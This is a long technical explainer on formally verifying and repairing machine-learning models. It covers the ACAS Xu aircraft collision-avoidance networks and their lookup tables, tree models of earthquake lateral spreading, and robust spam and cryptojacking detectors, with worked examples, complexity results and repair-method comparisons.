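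Proofs that use two copies of a model are harder when the model is a neural network. Katz and colleagues used two copies to check whether a small change to any input in a network's range could shift its scores. The second copy doubled the number of ReLU units, and Reluplex could complete the check only for small networks.

### How hard the problem can get

The competition results might suggest that proofs are now routine, but no known method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues showed why by turning logic puzzles into networks. Let a, b and c each be 1 for true or 0 for false. The expression

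1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute one such expression for each condition in a puzzle and add up the results. If the puzzle has n conditions, the output reaches n only when all of them are met. (A few extra units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) Proving that the output never reaches n is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows a method that always does this quickly.

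*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, a paper from September 2026, places this result in a wider classification. For ReLU networks, checking that every input in a region defined by linear inequalities leads to an output in another such region is co-NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that could always determine, in time polynomial in the size of the network, whether a counterexample exists would show that P = NP. Whether P = NP is an open question in computer science, but most researchers expect that it is false.

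The paper proves the same for monotonicity and for non-interference, the requirement that a private part of the input has no effect on the output. Non-interference has nearly the same form as a decision-keeping rule, so adding a second copy of the network makes the problem larger but does not move it into a harder complexity class. For tree ensembles, Naik and colleagues cite a proof that finding a sensitive pair is NP-hard, so a fast general method is equally unlikely there.

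These results concern the worst case, so a proof may still be feasible for a particular network of 300 units, as it is for the ACAS Xu networks with the three leading tools. The results also imply that success on one network is a poor guide to how long a proof will take on a larger one.

### Rounding, bugs and the edge of the region

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can introduce errors into the verifier's own calculations. Wang and colleagues give the example of a unit whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. A program that keeps seven decimal places stores this range as 0 to 0. If the next layer multiplies by 1,000, the program still computes 0, although the true value is at least 0.00001. ReluVal avoids this problem by always rounding the lower end of a range down and the upper end up. This makes the ranges slightly wider, but they still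 contain every true value.

Reluplex had no such protection. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 main steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that Reluplex's counterexamples to Property 2 on two networks, N₄,₂ and N₅,₃, were caused by rounding, and that neither network violates the property. If they are right, at most 34 of the 36 networks can violate Property 2, and at least one of the 35 violations reported in 2017 was false. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* also gives a figure of 34.

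The network also rounds when it runs, and not always in the same way. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples broke the rule on one machine and satisfied it on another. The organisers had not seen this in earlier years, and they scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one in a million. A proof that treats the network's arithmetic as exact could fail in the same way on an aircraft's computer if the rule holds only by a very small margin. One remedy is to prove a slightly stronger rule, for example that the COC score is lowest by at least 0.01. This works if the margin is larger than any error the hardware can introduce. Modelling the computer's arithmetic exactly is harder in theory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* cites a proof that verification then becomes PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class probably larger than co-NP.

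Verifiers also have bugs, and a false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a result that says only "proved" can't be checked this way. When tools disagreed in the competition, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if the counterexample worked. A wrong proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found the violation.

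Two of the benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers. One contains only rules that fail, with counterexamples that ordinary searches struggle to find, so any "proved" result probably points to a bug. The other turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all 100 right, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want every tool to have to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, agreement between tools that work differently is useful evidence. All three leading tools got the same totals for ACAS Xu, 139 proved and 47 violated.

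A proof also applies only to the weights that the verifier was given. Radiation or a faulty memory chip can change a stored weight, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that allowing for such changes makes verification much harder in theory, even for networks without ReLU units, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

Finally, a proof covers only the inputs in its premise region. The small network's output is at least 0.1 throughout the region used above, where x₁ is at least 0.6. If x₁ falls to 0.5 while x₂ is −0.5, both units give 0, and y is no longer positive. Similarly, a proof of Property 12 for N₃,₃ gives no assurance about an intruder 55,900 ft away, just under the rule's threshold, or about one flying at 61 ft/s.

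## Is the rule for the distant, slow aircraft itself correct?

Even if the network N₃,₃ obeys Property 12, and so advises "clear of conflict" (COC) for every distant, slow intruder, COC may not be the right advice for all of them. The lookup tables can be used to check the rule, because engineers calculated them from probabilities and penalties rather than from the published rules. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* checked the ten original properties on all five tables, one for each previous advisory, and found that Properties 1 and 2 fail on three of them.

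### Checking the tables

A binary decision diagram is a compact flow chart of yes-or-no tests. Suppose an alert should sound when an object is close and is also either fast or at the same height. A full tree of the three tests has seven branching points, but a diagram can give the same answer in every case with three. It tests closeness first and stops if the object is far away. Otherwise it tests speed and then, only for slow objects, height.

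Each ACAS Xu table has 10 values of τ, 12 of each speed, 41 of distance and 39 of each angle, which makes 89,799,840 states. The researchers numbered the values of each feature and wrote the numbers in binary, so 30 bits identify a state. They built a diagram for each advisory that gives "true" for exactly the states where the table gives that advisory. Neighbouring states usually share an advisory, so many branches merge. The finished program takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for the table itself, and matched every entry.

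To check a rule, the researchers combined a diagram of its premise region with a diagram of the states where the table gives the wrong advisory. Any state that satisfies both is a counterexample. If there are none, the rule holds for every entry in the table. The researchers looked up the counterexamples in the original tables and report that all were genuine.

| Property | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
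|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 2 | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 5 | holds | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| 6 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 7 | holds | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| 10 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |

The columns give the previous advisory. Properties 3, 4 and 9 also hold on all five tables, and Property 8 holds on the only table it applies to. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and Property 7 forbids strong turns when the aircraft are well separated vertically. Katz and colleagues wrote both for a previous advisory of COC, and both hold on that table.

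Properties 6 and 10 require COC for distant intruders. Both hold on all five tables, which is encouraging, but the researchers probably checked each at only one value of τ. Property 7 forbids strong turns at every distance, angle and speed, while Property 5 requires them in some cases. The COC table can satisfy both only if the researchers tested each property at the τ it was written for, which is 100 seconds for Property 7 and 0 for Property 5. If they did the same for the others, they checked Property 6 only at 0 seconds and Property 10 only at 20.

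### What the failures mean

Properties 1 and 2 set limits on the COC score. The diagrams contain only the chosen advisory, so they can't express either property. The study doesn't explain how the two properties were translated.

The researchers most likely read both properties as "the table advises COC". Both have the same premise region, so this reading would make them identical, and their results do match on all five tables. The researchers also checked the counterexamples against the tables. If that check included the scores, it is evidence against this reading, but it may have compared only the advisories.

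On this reading, the study tested the requirement of Property 12 on every table. The tables for a previous advisory of weak left or weak right give COC throughout the distant, slow region, while the other three sometimes give a turn. This agrees with the network result for Property 12, which concerns a previous advisory of weak right. These results don't show that any table ranks COC last, which would be a true violation of Property 2.

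It also weakens the study's conclusion that several properties proved on the networks fail on the tables. The proofs of Property 1 concern the size of a score, while the table result probably concerns the choice of advisory. Properties 5 and 7 fail on the tables for previous advisories with which Katz and colleagues did not test those properties on any network. None of these results clearly shows that a network satisfies a property that its own table violates.

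The tables are probably also newer than the one the networks were trained on, so a rule that suited the old table may not suit the new ones.

A short program could test whether the tables satisfy Properties 1 and 2, exactly as written, by reading all five scores for every state in the distant, slow region. If the grid were evenly spaced, that region would contain only about 61,000 of the 90 million states in each table.

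Even that would miss some encounters at the edges of the region, because the system rounds each encounter to the nearest state in the table. With 12 evenly spaced intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s, an intruder flying at 60 ft/s would get the advice for 109 ft/s. The rule covers this intruder, but the entry for 109 ft/s is outside the region, so a complete check also needs to include the entries just outside.

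### Distant, slow and on a collision course

The rule covers cases where the intruder is straight ahead and only 44 to 56 seconds from a collision, so an early turn might be reasonable.

The rules that hold on all five tables describe much safer encounters. Property 6 covers intruders at least 12,000 ft away and at least 0.7 radians from the ownship's nose, so aircraft that don't turn pass at least 12,000 × sin(0.7), or about 7,700 ft, apart. The same calculation for Property 10, which starts at 36,000 ft, gives about 23,000 ft.

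*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* adds Property 11, which requires COC when the intruder is directly behind the ownship, between 8,500 and 62,000 ft away, flying in nearly the same direction and no faster than the ownship. A slower intruder in this position falls further back, and one at the same speed stays at almost the same distance, although the study describes the intruder as approaching.

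| Rule | Smallest possible distance between the aircraft if neither turns | Tables on which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Properties 1 and 2 | 0 ft, after 44 to 56 seconds | weak left and weak right |
| Property 6 | about 7,700 ft | all five |
| Property 10 | about 23,000 ft | all five |
| Property 11 | about 8,500 ft | all five |

This pattern suggests that the tables break the distant, slow rule mainly on collision courses. The study doesn't list its counterexamples, so this is a guess, and the guess can't explain why the rule holds on two of the tables. Property 11 is also a fairly weak test because it covers narrow ranges of angles. If the 39 values of each angle are evenly spaced, those ranges include only one direction to the intruder and one relative heading.

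The failure on the COC table matters most. The system automatically issues COC for an intruder beyond 60,760 ft, so when the intruder first comes into range, the previous advisory is COC and the system uses that table. A turn advisory from that table in the distant, slow region would therefore start a new alert rather than continue an old one.

But on a direct approach the ownship crosses the whole region, from 60,760 to 55,948 ft, in about four seconds. The system makes one decision per second, so the rule and the table can disagree about only four or five advisories. Waiting would probably be safe, because there would still be time for a strong turn afterwards. An alert at this point would be early but perhaps not needless, because the system may well have to order a turn later.

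### Do the counterexamples matter?

Katz and colleagues report that the networks' violations of Property 2 were acceptable behaviour. The networks strongly favour their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away.

This explains why COC might not be the best advisory, but not fully why it would be the worst. A preference for the previous advisory should put only one of the four turns ahead of COC. The penalty for ending an alert too early is a better explanation, because it raises only the COC score and can apply in the distant, slow region. Neither explains the failure on the COC table, where repeating the previous advisory would mean giving COC again.

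Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, also asked experts to judge counterexamples. They grouped 2,662,704 inputs to one ACAS Xu network into clusters of similar inputs with the same advisory. The network should give that advisory throughout each cluster, so they used Reluplex to search the 40 densest clusters for exceptions and found some in six.

The network's developers then suggested a stricter test, in which a valid counterexample should have the same relative heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network gets right. Gopinath and colleagues repeated the search with those three features fixed, first at the values of each cluster's centre and then at the cluster's most common values. Counterexamples remained in four of the six clusters. For one of these counterexamples, the network advised a strong right turn when it should have advised COC.

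The experts agreed that these counterexamples were valid, but described them as border cases or cases covering a small range that were not interesting or important enough to worry about. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) later reported that the developers had validated "adversarial examples of interest". Both accounts describe the errors as real but differ on how much they matter. The earlier account is more informative because it gives the experts' reasons.

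Errors at the border between two advisories are less worrying because the two scores are nearly equal there, so the wrong choice is only slightly worse by the table's measure. But Gopinath and colleagues did not choose their clusters from the distant, slow region, and an unexpected turn there might lie far from any border. To find out, an engineer would have to compare the scores at the counterexample and check how far the unwanted advisory extends around it.

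### Which should decide, the table or the rule?

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* ends with the question of where the "ground truth" for ACAS Xu lies. It could be the advice in the tables or operational rules that express what people expect a collision avoidance system to do.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* treats the tables as the requirements that a network must meet, because they belong to a recognised standard, and argues that the ten properties have no explicit link to that standard and are too few to certify a system. The tables give an answer for every state, while the distant, slow rule covers only a tiny part of the networks' input range. The tables also account for the previous advisory, the time left and uncertainty about what the intruder will do, none of which appears in the rule's limits on distance and speed.

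The tables are approximations too, so they can also be wrong. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues explain that dynamic programming first produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing states where the scores changed smoothly, and this smaller table became the "original" that networks were meant to imitate. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, a single large network trained on this table outperformed it on the paper's measures of safety and operation. Julian and colleagues suggest that the network smoothed over irregularities caused by the table's grid, in which case a network that disagrees with the table isn't always wrong.

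The tables also depend on the penalties and probabilities that the designers chose. If these are wrong, a perfect copy of the table will be wrong too, and comparing the two can't reveal the error. Finding it requires a standard that doesn't depend on the table's scores. For a related system, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* gets such a standard by using the motion of the two aircraft to work out where following an advisory is safe.

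Katz and colleagues used both kinds of authority in the same paper. Property 8 requires a network to advise COC or another weak left when the previous advisory was weak left and the aircraft are far apart vertically. They found a case where the network broke this property and also disagreed with the lookup table, so they called it a discrepancy and planned to retrain the network. The newer table for a previous weak left obeys Property 8, which supports their decision. But when the networks broke Property 2, Katz and colleagues accepted the behaviour and set the rule aside.

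These choices are compatible, since the table is the better standard for judging whether a network faithfully replaces it, and an independent rule is more useful for finding faults in the table itself. But an independent rule needs its own justification, and the justification for the distant, slow rule is weak. Its thresholds seem to be round numbers in the networks' scaled units, and it includes collision courses for no stated reason. Its failure on three tables is therefore better evidence that its premise region was badly chosen than that ACAS Xu has a fault.

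### Choosing better thresholds

The rule limits distance and speed separately, but the danger depends more on how soon the aircraft could meet and how far apart they would pass. Requiring a fast ownship makes the rule harder to justify, because it makes the intruder relatively slow but shortens the time to a collision. To guarantee at least 60 seconds before a collision at closing speeds of up to 1,260 ft/s, the rule would have to start at 60 × 1,260 = 75,600 ft, which is beyond the networks' range.

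Lowering the ownship's speed would work better. At the existing distance threshold, the aircraft need at least 60 seconds to meet if they close at no more than 932 ft/s. With the intruder still limited to 60 ft/s, the ownship could fly at up to 872 ft/s. Property 13 similarly requires both aircraft to be slow.

Another option is to keep the speeds and exclude intruders within 10 degrees of the ownship's nose, which would keep about 94 per cent of directions. At these speeds, the intruder's movement can change the direction of approach by at most about 3 degrees, so the aircraft would pass at least 55,948 × sin(7°), or about 6,800 ft, apart. An engineer could check the excluded directions with a different rule, such as one that allows an early turn but not a turn towards the intruder's path.

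The rule may also need to depend on the previous advisory. After a turn advisory, it could accept either COC or the same turn again, as Property 8 does, so that the system could finish an alert but not switch to the opposite turn. After COC, the rule could still require COC, because there would be no alert to finish.

If the rule is meant to test both the table and the network, the engineer should choose the time and passing distance from operational needs before looking at what the table does. A rule whose thresholds come from finding where the table already gives COC can test whether a network copies the table, but it can't test the table itself, which would pass automatically. Running the check at several nearby thresholds would also show whether a failure is confined to a narrow border or continues well into the region.

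## Can a model that fails the check be corrected?

An engineer can usually remove a counterexample, but the correction may turn some correct decisions into wrong ones. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* gives a detailed example by checking the same four rules on models trained under different restrictions.

The data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. The ground moved sideways by more than 0.3 m at 42 per cent of them. Each site has four features: the depth of the groundwater, the slope, the strength of the shaking, and the distance to the nearest free face (an open edge, such as a river bank, that the ground can slide towards).

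| Rule | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater | groundwater deeper than 5 m | predict no spreading |
| Shaking | stronger shaking, all else equal | the predicted risk must not fall |
| Distance | free face more than 2.5 km away and shaking below 0.35 g | predict no spreading |
| Flat ground | as for distance, with a slope below 0.1 per cent | predict no spreading |

The distance rule has the same form as the rule for distant, slow aircraft. Its thresholds come from local experience. 2.5 km is farther than any spreading recorded in Christchurch, and the weakest shaking with confirmed spreading there was 0.37 g. Only four training sites met the condition, and none spread. The flat-ground rule covers part of the same region, so a model that obeys the distance rule also obeys the flat-ground rule.

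The study used two kinds of model. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The explainable boosting machine, called the additive model below, adds up separate contributions from single features and pairs of features. Some versions had monotone constraints, which meant that increasing a constrained feature could move the score in only one direction.

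| Model | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | fails | fails | fails | fails | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, three features constrained | fails | holds | fails | fails | 69.3% |
| Additive, unconstrained | fails | fails | fails | fails | 80.1% |
| Additive, shaking constrained | fails | holds | fails | fails | 70.5% |
| Additive, all four features constrained | fails | holds | holds | holds | 67.2% |

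The constraints on XGBoost covered every feature except slope. They lowered accuracy by 13.2 percentage points and fixed only the model's failure on the shaking rule. A solver proved that the fix worked in 0.6 seconds by checking the 100 trees one at a time, which is enough because if no tree's output falls as the shaking grows, their sum can't fall either. Comparing two copies of the whole model gave the same answer but took 480 seconds.

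Some failures are much more serious than others. The unconstrained XGBoost model, which produced the counterexample at 2.501 km and 0.33 g, breaks the distance rule only between 2.500 and 2.505 km on almost flat ground. A grid of 1.6 billion test points missed this strip because the first grid distance beyond the threshold was about 2.513 km. The model would have passed a distance rule that started 10 m farther out. The unconstrained additive model has a more serious fault because it also fails at 2.72 km, well inside the region. The groundwater fault in XGBoost is also more serious, since it persists at every threshold the study tried from 3 to 6 m.

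### Why a direction constraint can't enforce a threshold

A pair of small trees, which the study uses to explain its solver, also shows why monotone constraints are not enough. The first tree gives these scores:

| Groundwater | Shaking below 0.42 g | Shaking of 0.42 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| shallower than 2.5 m | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 m or deeper | −0.1 | 0.05 |

The second tree adds 0.2 if the free face is less than 1 km away and subtracts 0.3 otherwise. The model predicts spreading if the total is positive.

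Deeper groundwater and a more distant free face lower the score, and stronger shaking raises it, as they should. But a site with groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g scores 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so the model predicts spreading and breaks the groundwater rule. The rule requires every score in a region to be at or below zero. A monotone constraint doesn't ensure this, because it only controls the order of two sites' scores, and both can be positive while in the right order.

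The fully constrained additive model had the same fault. It gave a site with groundwater at 5.003 m a 50.3 per cent probability of spreading, because the free face was only 3 m away and the shaking was fairly strong.

Monotone constraints make such a fault easier to correct. In a fully monotone model, the highest score in the groundwater region is at a single corner, where the water is just over 5 m deep, the free face is closest, the slope is steepest and the shaking is strongest. Subtracting that score from every prediction would satisfy the rule. In the two-tree model, this means subtracting 0.25, which also changes the prediction for sites with shallow water, strong shaking and a distant free face. Their score drops from 0.2 to −0.05, although the rule doesn't require this.

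### Overriding the model

A more targeted correction changes the output only inside the premise region. The program runs the model as usual, but if the groundwater is deeper than 5 m and the score is positive, it replaces the score with zero. The study mentions this method, known as clamping, as a possible extension. It can enforce any required-decision rule unless another rule requires a different decision in the same region.

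Clamping would also preserve the shaking rule. The groundwater clamp treats two sites the same if they differ only in shaking, and the distance clamp lowers scores only where the shaking is weak. The additive model constrained only on shaking could therefore satisfy all four rules with two clamps. Its accuracy before clamping is 70.5 per cent, higher than the fully constrained model's 67.2. The distance clamp can't cause an error on the four training sites in its region. The groundwater clamp would cause an error at any site that spread despite having deep groundwater.

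The drawback of clamping is that it does not fix the model itself. If the model wrongly gives a high risk to a site with groundwater at 5.65 m, the clamp corrects that prediction but not the one for a similar site at 4.99 m. The prediction then jumps at 5 m for no physical reason. If the finished program passes the check after clamping, the network or tree ensemble inside it may still be wrong just outside the region.

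ACAS Xu already has one override, which automatically advises "clear of conflict" (COC) beyond 60,760 ft. Extending this override to all distant, slow intruders would make the system satisfy Property 12 for every previous advisory and every τ. It would also suppress any early turn when the aircraft are on a collision course, including turns specified in the lookup tables, so the property has to be right before anyone enforces it this way.

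### Why the constraints cost so much accuracy

Constraining only the effect of shaking lowered the additive model's performance by 9.6 points, about three-quarters of the loss from constraining all four features. This is odd, because the shaking rule is a physical law and the least disputable of the four.

One possible reason is that all the sites come from a single earthquake. The strength of the shaking then depends on where a site is, so a flexible model can use it to infer local soil conditions that the four features leave out. This also helps on the test sites, because they come from the same earthquake. In another earthquake, shaking would vary differently with location, and the unconstrained model might lose much of its advantage. Testing the models on a second earthquake would show whether this is the explanation.

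The study also compared 33 variants of the models on the shaking rule, using 120 sampled series of inputs in which only the shaking changed. Unconstrained models were 74 to 84 per cent accurate but almost always broke the rule, while constrained models always passed but were only 67 to 71 per cent accurate. A model that always predicted "no spreading" would satisfy all four rules and still be right at about 58 per cent of sites, so compliance means little unless accuracy is reported too.

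### When an explanation looks reasonable

Engineers often inspect a model with SHAP, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from each feature. The earthquake study applied it to a site where the unconstrained XGBoost model predicted spreading with 91 per cent probability, even though the groundwater was 5.65 m deep.

| Feature | Value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to free face | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
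| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

The explanation looks sensible, because a fairly close free face, strong shaking and a steep slope all suggest spreading. Groundwater, the feature that makes the prediction a violation, comes last. The total score was 2.31, so groundwater would have had to contribute about −2.4 to prevent the false alarm.

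SHAP described this prediction correctly, and the fault is visible because the last number is too small. But an engineer would notice that only if they already knew that deep groundwater should outweigh everything else. Someone who knows this can write it as a rule and have a solver check that the model follows it for every input.

### Retraining the ACAS Xu networks

For neural networks, a common approach is to keep training until the counterexamples disappear. *SpecRepair* does this in a loop:

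1. It turns the rule into a margin that is negative when the network breaks the rule. For Property 2, which forbids COC from having the highest score, the margin is the highest of the other four scores minus the COC score.
2. An optimiser searches the premise region for the input with the lowest margin.
3. If the margin there is negative, the program adds a penalty for that counterexample to the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce.
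4. It retrains the network from its current weights. If the counterexample survives, the program doubles its penalty weight and trains again.
5. It repeats the search. When the search finds nothing more, a verifier tries to prove the rule, and any counterexample it finds goes back to step 3.

The loss that the network minimises is

ordinary loss + Σ μᵢ × max(0, −mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the margin at counterexample i and μᵢ is its penalty weight, initially 1. Suppose COC scores 40 and the highest other score is 35. The margin is −5, so the penalty is 5. If retraining doesn't change these scores, the penalty rises to 10, then 20, until correcting the fault matters more than small errors elsewhere. Once the margin reaches zero, the penalty disappears.

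The ordinary loss is meant to preserve the network's other decisions, but it requires training data, and the original data for ACAS Xu are not public. So the researchers drew random inputs and used the original network's scores as the correct answers. The repaired network learns to copy the original, including any faults the rule doesn't cover. In the results below, "accuracy" is the share of inputs on which the two networks give the same advisory.

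| Method | Successful repairs | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | not applicable | 10,832 s |

SpecRepair solved 28 of the 36 repair problems in the test. All 28 were on Property 2, which accounted for 33 of the problems. nRepair, which sends the violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, solved one more and was much faster, but it changed about one advisory in eight. DL2 adds the rule to the training loss but doesn't prove that the final network obeys it, and most of its networks still broke the rule. Minimal modification uses a verifier to look for a small change in the weights, and it ran out of time on every problem it was tried on.

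*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* reports better results with an improved version of SpecRepair. The new version repaired all 34 networks that violate Property 2, each within three hours, with a median accuracy of 99.6 per cent.

The typical repair changed 0.4 per cent of advisories, although the distant, slow region that needed repair makes up only about 0.02 per cent of the input range. If the comparison covered the range evenly, at least 19 in every 20 changes were outside that region. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because the original networks often disagree with the lookup tables. Comparing the repaired networks with the tables would help show whether they were.

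SpecRepair made the network N₂,₇ satisfy Property 2, but the repaired network gave the same advisory as the original on only 14.5 per cent of inputs. Its scores had changed by just 0.15 on average, so the best two scores must be very close for most inputs, and a small shift changes the advisory. In the later study, agreement for the same network was 99.5 per cent with one way of finding counterexamples and 14.5 per cent with another. A proof that the repaired network satisfies the property doesn't show whether its other advisories have changed, so the engineer has to compare all the advisories with the original's before accepting a repair.

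### Does the repair loop always end?

Removing one counterexample can create another, so the repair loop might never finish. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* proves that the loop finishes for linear models and single ReLU units if the rule is linear, the region of inputs it applies to is bounded, and the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. The loop can run forever if the region is unbounded, and it is not known whether it always finishes for whole networks with bounded regions, such as those for ACAS Xu.

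The correction process can also run forever if the verifier returns an arbitrary counterexample instead of the worst one. Suppose a model has one adjustable number θ and computes θ − x. The rule requires a result of at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and training keeps θ as close to 0 as it can, so the right answer is θ = 1. If the verifier starts with the worst counterexample, x = 1, one correction is enough. But it might return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Training raises θ just enough to fix each one, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

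The experiments showed no sign of an endless loop. Stopping at the first counterexample repaired every ACAS Xu network, while searching for the worst one repaired only 82.5 per cent, because the longer searches used up the three hours.

These successful repairs enforced Property 2, a weak rule that still allows a network to advise a needless turn. The same loop could use the margin for Property 12, but neither study tried this. Katz and colleagues also considered the original violations acceptable. The repairs are therefore good evidence that the method works, but much weaker evidence that the repaired networks would make flight safer.

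### Training with the rule built in

Engineers can also enforce a rule while they build the model. Chen and colleagues did this for classifiers that detect Twitter spam and cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. A detector shouldn't depend too heavily on features that attackers can easily change, such as the number of tweets an account sends.

To decide which changes were cheap, the researchers studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost an average of $1,598, against $298 for longer names, so the researchers treated name length as easy to change only from five characters upwards. These prices give the boundary a practical justification, which the thresholds for distant, slow aircraft lack.

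Two of their rules limit what an attacker can gain. If x and x′ differ only in features that are easy to change, then:

- stability requires the scores F(x) and F(x′) to differ by no more than a constant c for each changed feature;
- high confidence requires x′ to count as malicious if the model gave x a malicious probability of at least 98 per cent.

The high-confidence rule is a one-sided decision-keeping rule. It protects only confident detections, so the easy features can still influence doubtful cases.

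Stability guarantees an unchanged decision only when c is small. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, a malicious probability of 98 per cent corresponds to a score of about 3.9, and the decision changes below 0. The researchers set c at 0.1 for cryptojacking, so changing one feature can't reverse a confident detection. They set c at 8 for the Twitter data, so changing one feature could lower a stable model's score from 3.9 to −4.1, a malicious probability of less than 2 per cent.

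One training method adds decision trees one at a time and corrects the whole model before adding the next tree. Suppose a website's risk score should never fall when it has more background processes, but the verifier finds that a site with three gets a lower score than an otherwise identical site with one. If the model stores the score for the one-process site as an adjustable number R₁ and the score for the three-process site as R₂, the program adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂ and retrains. It repeats this until the verifier can prove the rule for every input.

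| Model | Cryptojacking detected | False alarms | Spam accounts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 100% | 0.3% | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Stability | 100% | 0.3% | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 100% | 0.3% | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| All rules together | 100% | 3.2% | 81.6% | 2.4% |

A single rule reduced performance only slightly, but combining rules reduced it more. Four rules together raised false alarms for cryptojacking about tenfold, and five rules lowered detection of spam accounts by 5.4 points. The median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for a larger set of spam links, compared with one minute for an ordinary model.

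The individual rules still reduced performance much less than the shaking constraint did in the earthquake models. One likely reason is that the spam account model had 15 features, so it could use the others when a rule limited one of them, while the earthquake models had only four.

For neural networks, *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* builds the rule into the loss from the start. In simplified form, training minimises

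λ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − λ) × (largest violation found in the premise region).

The engineer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At 1, training uses only the data, and at 0 it uses only the rule. At each step, a gradient search looks for the worst violation anywhere in the region, so the penalty applies even where there are no training examples. SpecRepair, by contrast, applies its penalties at counterexamples it has already collected.

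The framework also has to turn the logic of a rule into a number that training can reduce. For Property 12, it could use the same margin that guides a search for counterexamples. More complicated rules use "and" and "or", which can be translated into numbers in several ways. The framework's paper cites proofs that no translation has all the desirable properties, so the choice can affect what the network learns.

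This approach requires an extra search during training and some trial and error to choose λ. It also provides no guarantee, because the search can miss the worst violation and training may leave a small penalty in place to fit the data better. Chen and colleagues used a similar method to train networks on rules about small changes around the training examples. When they attacked these networks, they found that most violated the corresponding rules that cover all inputs, not just those near the training examples. A network trained this way may be easier to verify, but it still needs a proof.

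### Falling back on the lookup table

Engineers can correct an ACAS Xu network in a way that isn't possible for the earthquake and spam models, because ACAS Xu's lookup tables contain an answer for every state. They can compare the network with the tables in advance, store the table entries where the two disagree, and use those entries in flight instead of the network's advice. The stored entries are called a safety net.

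The safety net corrects the network at the table's grid points. The network also accepts values between those points, where its advice can change even if its advice at the nearest point is right. Rounding each encounter to the nearest grid point before running the network ensures that the safety net covers every input the network receives.

The disadvantage is memory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* compares the options for each previous advisory:

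| Representation | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 944 MB | 944 MB | 944 MB | 944 MB | 944 MB |
| Nine networks | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |
| Networks with safety net | at least 65 MB | at least 65 MB | at least 65 MB | at least 65 MB | at least 65 MB |
| Decision diagram | 2.7 MB | 1.8 MB | 1.8 MB | 2.8 MB | 2.8 MB |

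The five decision diagrams take up 11.9 MB in total, compared with 4,720 MB for the tables. They need more memory than the networks but give the same advisory as the tables in every state.

The comparison overstates how well the diagrams compress the data, because they store only the best advisory, while the tables store a score for each one. A table has about 90 million states and uses about ten bytes for each, enough for five two-byte scores. Recording one of five advisories takes three bits, so a plain list of advisories would need about 34 MB. By this calculation, discarding the scores accounts for most of the reduction, and the diagrams shrink the remaining data by a factor of 12 to 19.

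The figure for the safety net is also uncertain because it comes from another study, which kept one of the table's inputs fixed, and it may not apply to these networks and tables. If the figure does apply, the networks and their safety net would take up more space than the plain list of advisories, and the main remaining reason to use networks would be to compress the scores.

The diagrams are also faster. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took an average of 3 to 7 microseconds per decision, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. The difference hardly matters for a single encounter, because ACAS Xu makes only one decision per second and even the slowest network run took about 16 milliseconds. Memory and exactness are better reasons to choose the diagrams.

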